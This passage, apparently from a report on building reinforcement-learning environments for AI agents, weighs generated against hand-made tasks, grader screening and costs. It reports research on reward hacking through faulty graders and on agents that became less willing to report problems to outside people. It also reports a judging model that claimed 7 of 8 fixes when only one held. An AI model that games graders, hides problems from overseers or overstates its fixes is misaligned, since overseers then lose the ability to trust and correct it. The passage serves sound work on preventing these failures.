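Unscreened generated tasks would be cheaper than hand-made ones if computing cost less than about $1,700 per task, or if fewer than a third of the generated tasks were faulty. Screening saves money if it costs less than the computing it avoids. With the original figures, it would need to catch only about one fault in ten to do so.

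Erdil and colleagues' argument for expensive tasks supports spending money on quality. But screening tasks also improves quality, and here it costs a tenth as much per task as having experts write them.

### How realistic the assumptions are

The 40 per cent fault rate lies between the estimates for Agent World Model (12 to 14 per cent) and EnvScaler (47 to 57 per cent). *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compared four ways of generating environments, and each needed 194 to 210 candidates to produce 100 that passed automatic verification. Rejecting about half the candidates added little computation, since each method used fewer than 3 million tokens in total. By comparison, Erdil and colleagues' projection implies 32 million tokens for 64 attempts at a single task.

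The 5 per cent rate for human work may be optimistic. The makers of Scale AI's coding benchmark *SWE-Bench Pro* describe all its tasks as human-verified, but *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that OpenAI audited the benchmark and estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. The benchmark's maintainers later repaired or retired 480 of its 731 public tasks. A program had drawn these tasks from the history of existing software and people had checked them, so tasks that experts write from scratch may have fewer faults.

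That repair took 404 hours of engineers' time, or 33 minutes for each of the 731 tasks. At $150 an hour, this suggests that screening costs about $83 per task, close to the $100 assumed above.

It did not catch everything. When Rajan had a language model attack 100 of the repaired tasks, the graders for 23 of them accepted a wrong solution. If 23 per cent of the screened tasks in the calculation remained faulty, a sound task would cost about $3,290, still less than a hand-made one. This figure is pessimistic, because a grader that a deliberate attack can fool may still work for most ordinary attempts.

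Programs and language models can do some of the screening. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways to find and repair faults in generated websites. Simple rules took half a minute per site but raised the share of tasks that could be completed by less than 5 percentage points. With a single GPT-4 verifier, the share reached 70.4 per cent in 12 minutes per site, and with the full system it reached 94.8 per cent in 18 minutes. The most valuable verifier checked whether each task could be completed. Without it, the trained agent's success on new generated sites fell from 58.7 to 38.5 per cent. Success fell to 44.9 per cent without the checks on content and to 48.8 per cent without the check for consistency between pages.

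Li and colleagues' survey lists four weaknesses of synthetic environments: errors, low difficulty, little variety and poor fidelity. The calculation accounts only for errors, but a task without errors can still have the other weaknesses. If experts write harder or more realistic tasks, agents may learn more from each one. A hand-made task would be worth its price if agents learned about 39 per cent more from it than from a screened, generated one. None of the studies described here, including the CoreCraft study, has measured that difference.

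### Faults that teach the wrong behaviour

The calculation also counts only the money wasted on a faulty task. That is roughly right for an impossible task, which gives GRPO nothing to reinforce, but a grader that accepts wrong work does more harm.

Rajan measured how often this had happened in published training data for coding agents. He ran solutions that had passed their tests alongside the known correct fixes, and had language models review the cases where the two behaved differently. The models classified 6.9 per cent of solutions as wrong in one collection, 5.4 per cent in a second and 2.3 per cent in a third. No person labelled these cases, and the 6.9 per cent figure ranged from 6.4 to 10.5 per cent depending on how he combined the reviews.

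The consequences are uncertain. Rajan cites research in which models that learned reward hacking in coding environments later misbehaved more widely. He also cites an experiment in which training with leaky graders changed scores on new tasks by only 0.20 points. The two results are compatible, because a model can learn bad habits that the test doesn't measure.

If each faulty task cancelled half the benefit of a sound one, the cost per sound task would rise to about $3,675 for hand-made tasks and $6,010 for unscreened generated ones. Perfectly screened tasks would still cost $2,575, so the case for screening gets stronger as faulty tasks do more harm.

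Letting a language model repair graders is risky unless the repairs are checked. In Rajan's study, 61.9 per cent of the tests that a model wrote to block wrong solutions also rejected the correct one. In a run without a filter for such tests, a judging model reported that 7 of 8 tasks were fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one fix. A repaired grader should therefore accept a known good solution and reject a known bad one before anyone uses it for training.

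Omissions in a grader can also do harm. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of agents across 147 environments. The agents almost always refused harmful actions throughout training, but in two of three test scenarios, including one about a cyberattack, they became less likely to report problems to people outside the team. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded such reports, although their experiments don't isolate the cause. Similarly, a refund agent might stop passing suspicious cases to a manager if it gets no credit for doing so.

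### Deciding part by part

People should decide what the job is, how often each kind of case occurs, and what counts as success. A generator has no independent way to learn these things, and a mistake in any of them affects every task. A language model can still write the grader's code once people have stated, for example, what a correct refund requires.

The tools and screens should come from the real system wherever possible, because a designer's improvements can mislead the agent as much as a generator's mistakes. Names, products and past orders are good things to generate, since the agent should look them up anyway. But invented facts would be useless or harmful to an agent that has to know facts without looking them up.

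An algorithm can choose the order of the tasks, as long as hidden facts still occur as often as they do in reality. Zarov and colleagues used prioritised level replay to order the tasks, and other algorithms to choose the environments and time limits.

How far to go beyond these defaults should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. If a wrong answer about a parcel means only that the shop has to send an apology by email, generated tasks with automatic checks may be enough. For large refunds or suspected fraud, it is worth paying experts to write at least some of the tasks and review the rest.

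| Part of the environment | Who or what should specify it | Under what conditions | Check needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of work and their frequencies | People, using real records | Where no records exist, experienced staff estimate them | Compare the mix of tasks with recent records |
| Observations and actions | The real system, copied closely | A language model fills gaps only if nobody can get the real tool descriptions | Run the trained agent in the real interface |
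| Records and business rules | People state the rules; people or a language model write the code | Use a learned simulator only if nobody can run or copy the system | Replay recorded actions and compare the resulting records |
| Physics | People build the simulator; an algorithm tunes it | Use real measurements for the ranges, and some real episodes if the robot handles objects | Predict measurements kept out of the tuning, then try the robot |
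| Customers and other people | A language model, from scripts that people approve | Real conversations exist to compare with | Have people play the part in a sample of tasks |
| Names, products and other content | Coded rules or a language model | The agent's job is to look facts up | Read its attempts for shortcuts, then test it on real content |
| Tasks | A generator for common cases; experts for rare or costly ones | Screening costs less than the computing it saves | Have a person or a different model solve them without seeing the answer |
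| Order of training tasks | An algorithm | Facts the agent can't observe stay at their real frequencies | Compare with random order, and count what the agent trained on |
| Grader | People define success; code checks it; a model judges only what code can't | Experts write the criteria where mistakes are costly | Run it on known good and known bad attempts |
| Final test | People, using real tasks kept out of training | Always | Repeat it for each version of the agent and replace outdated tasks |
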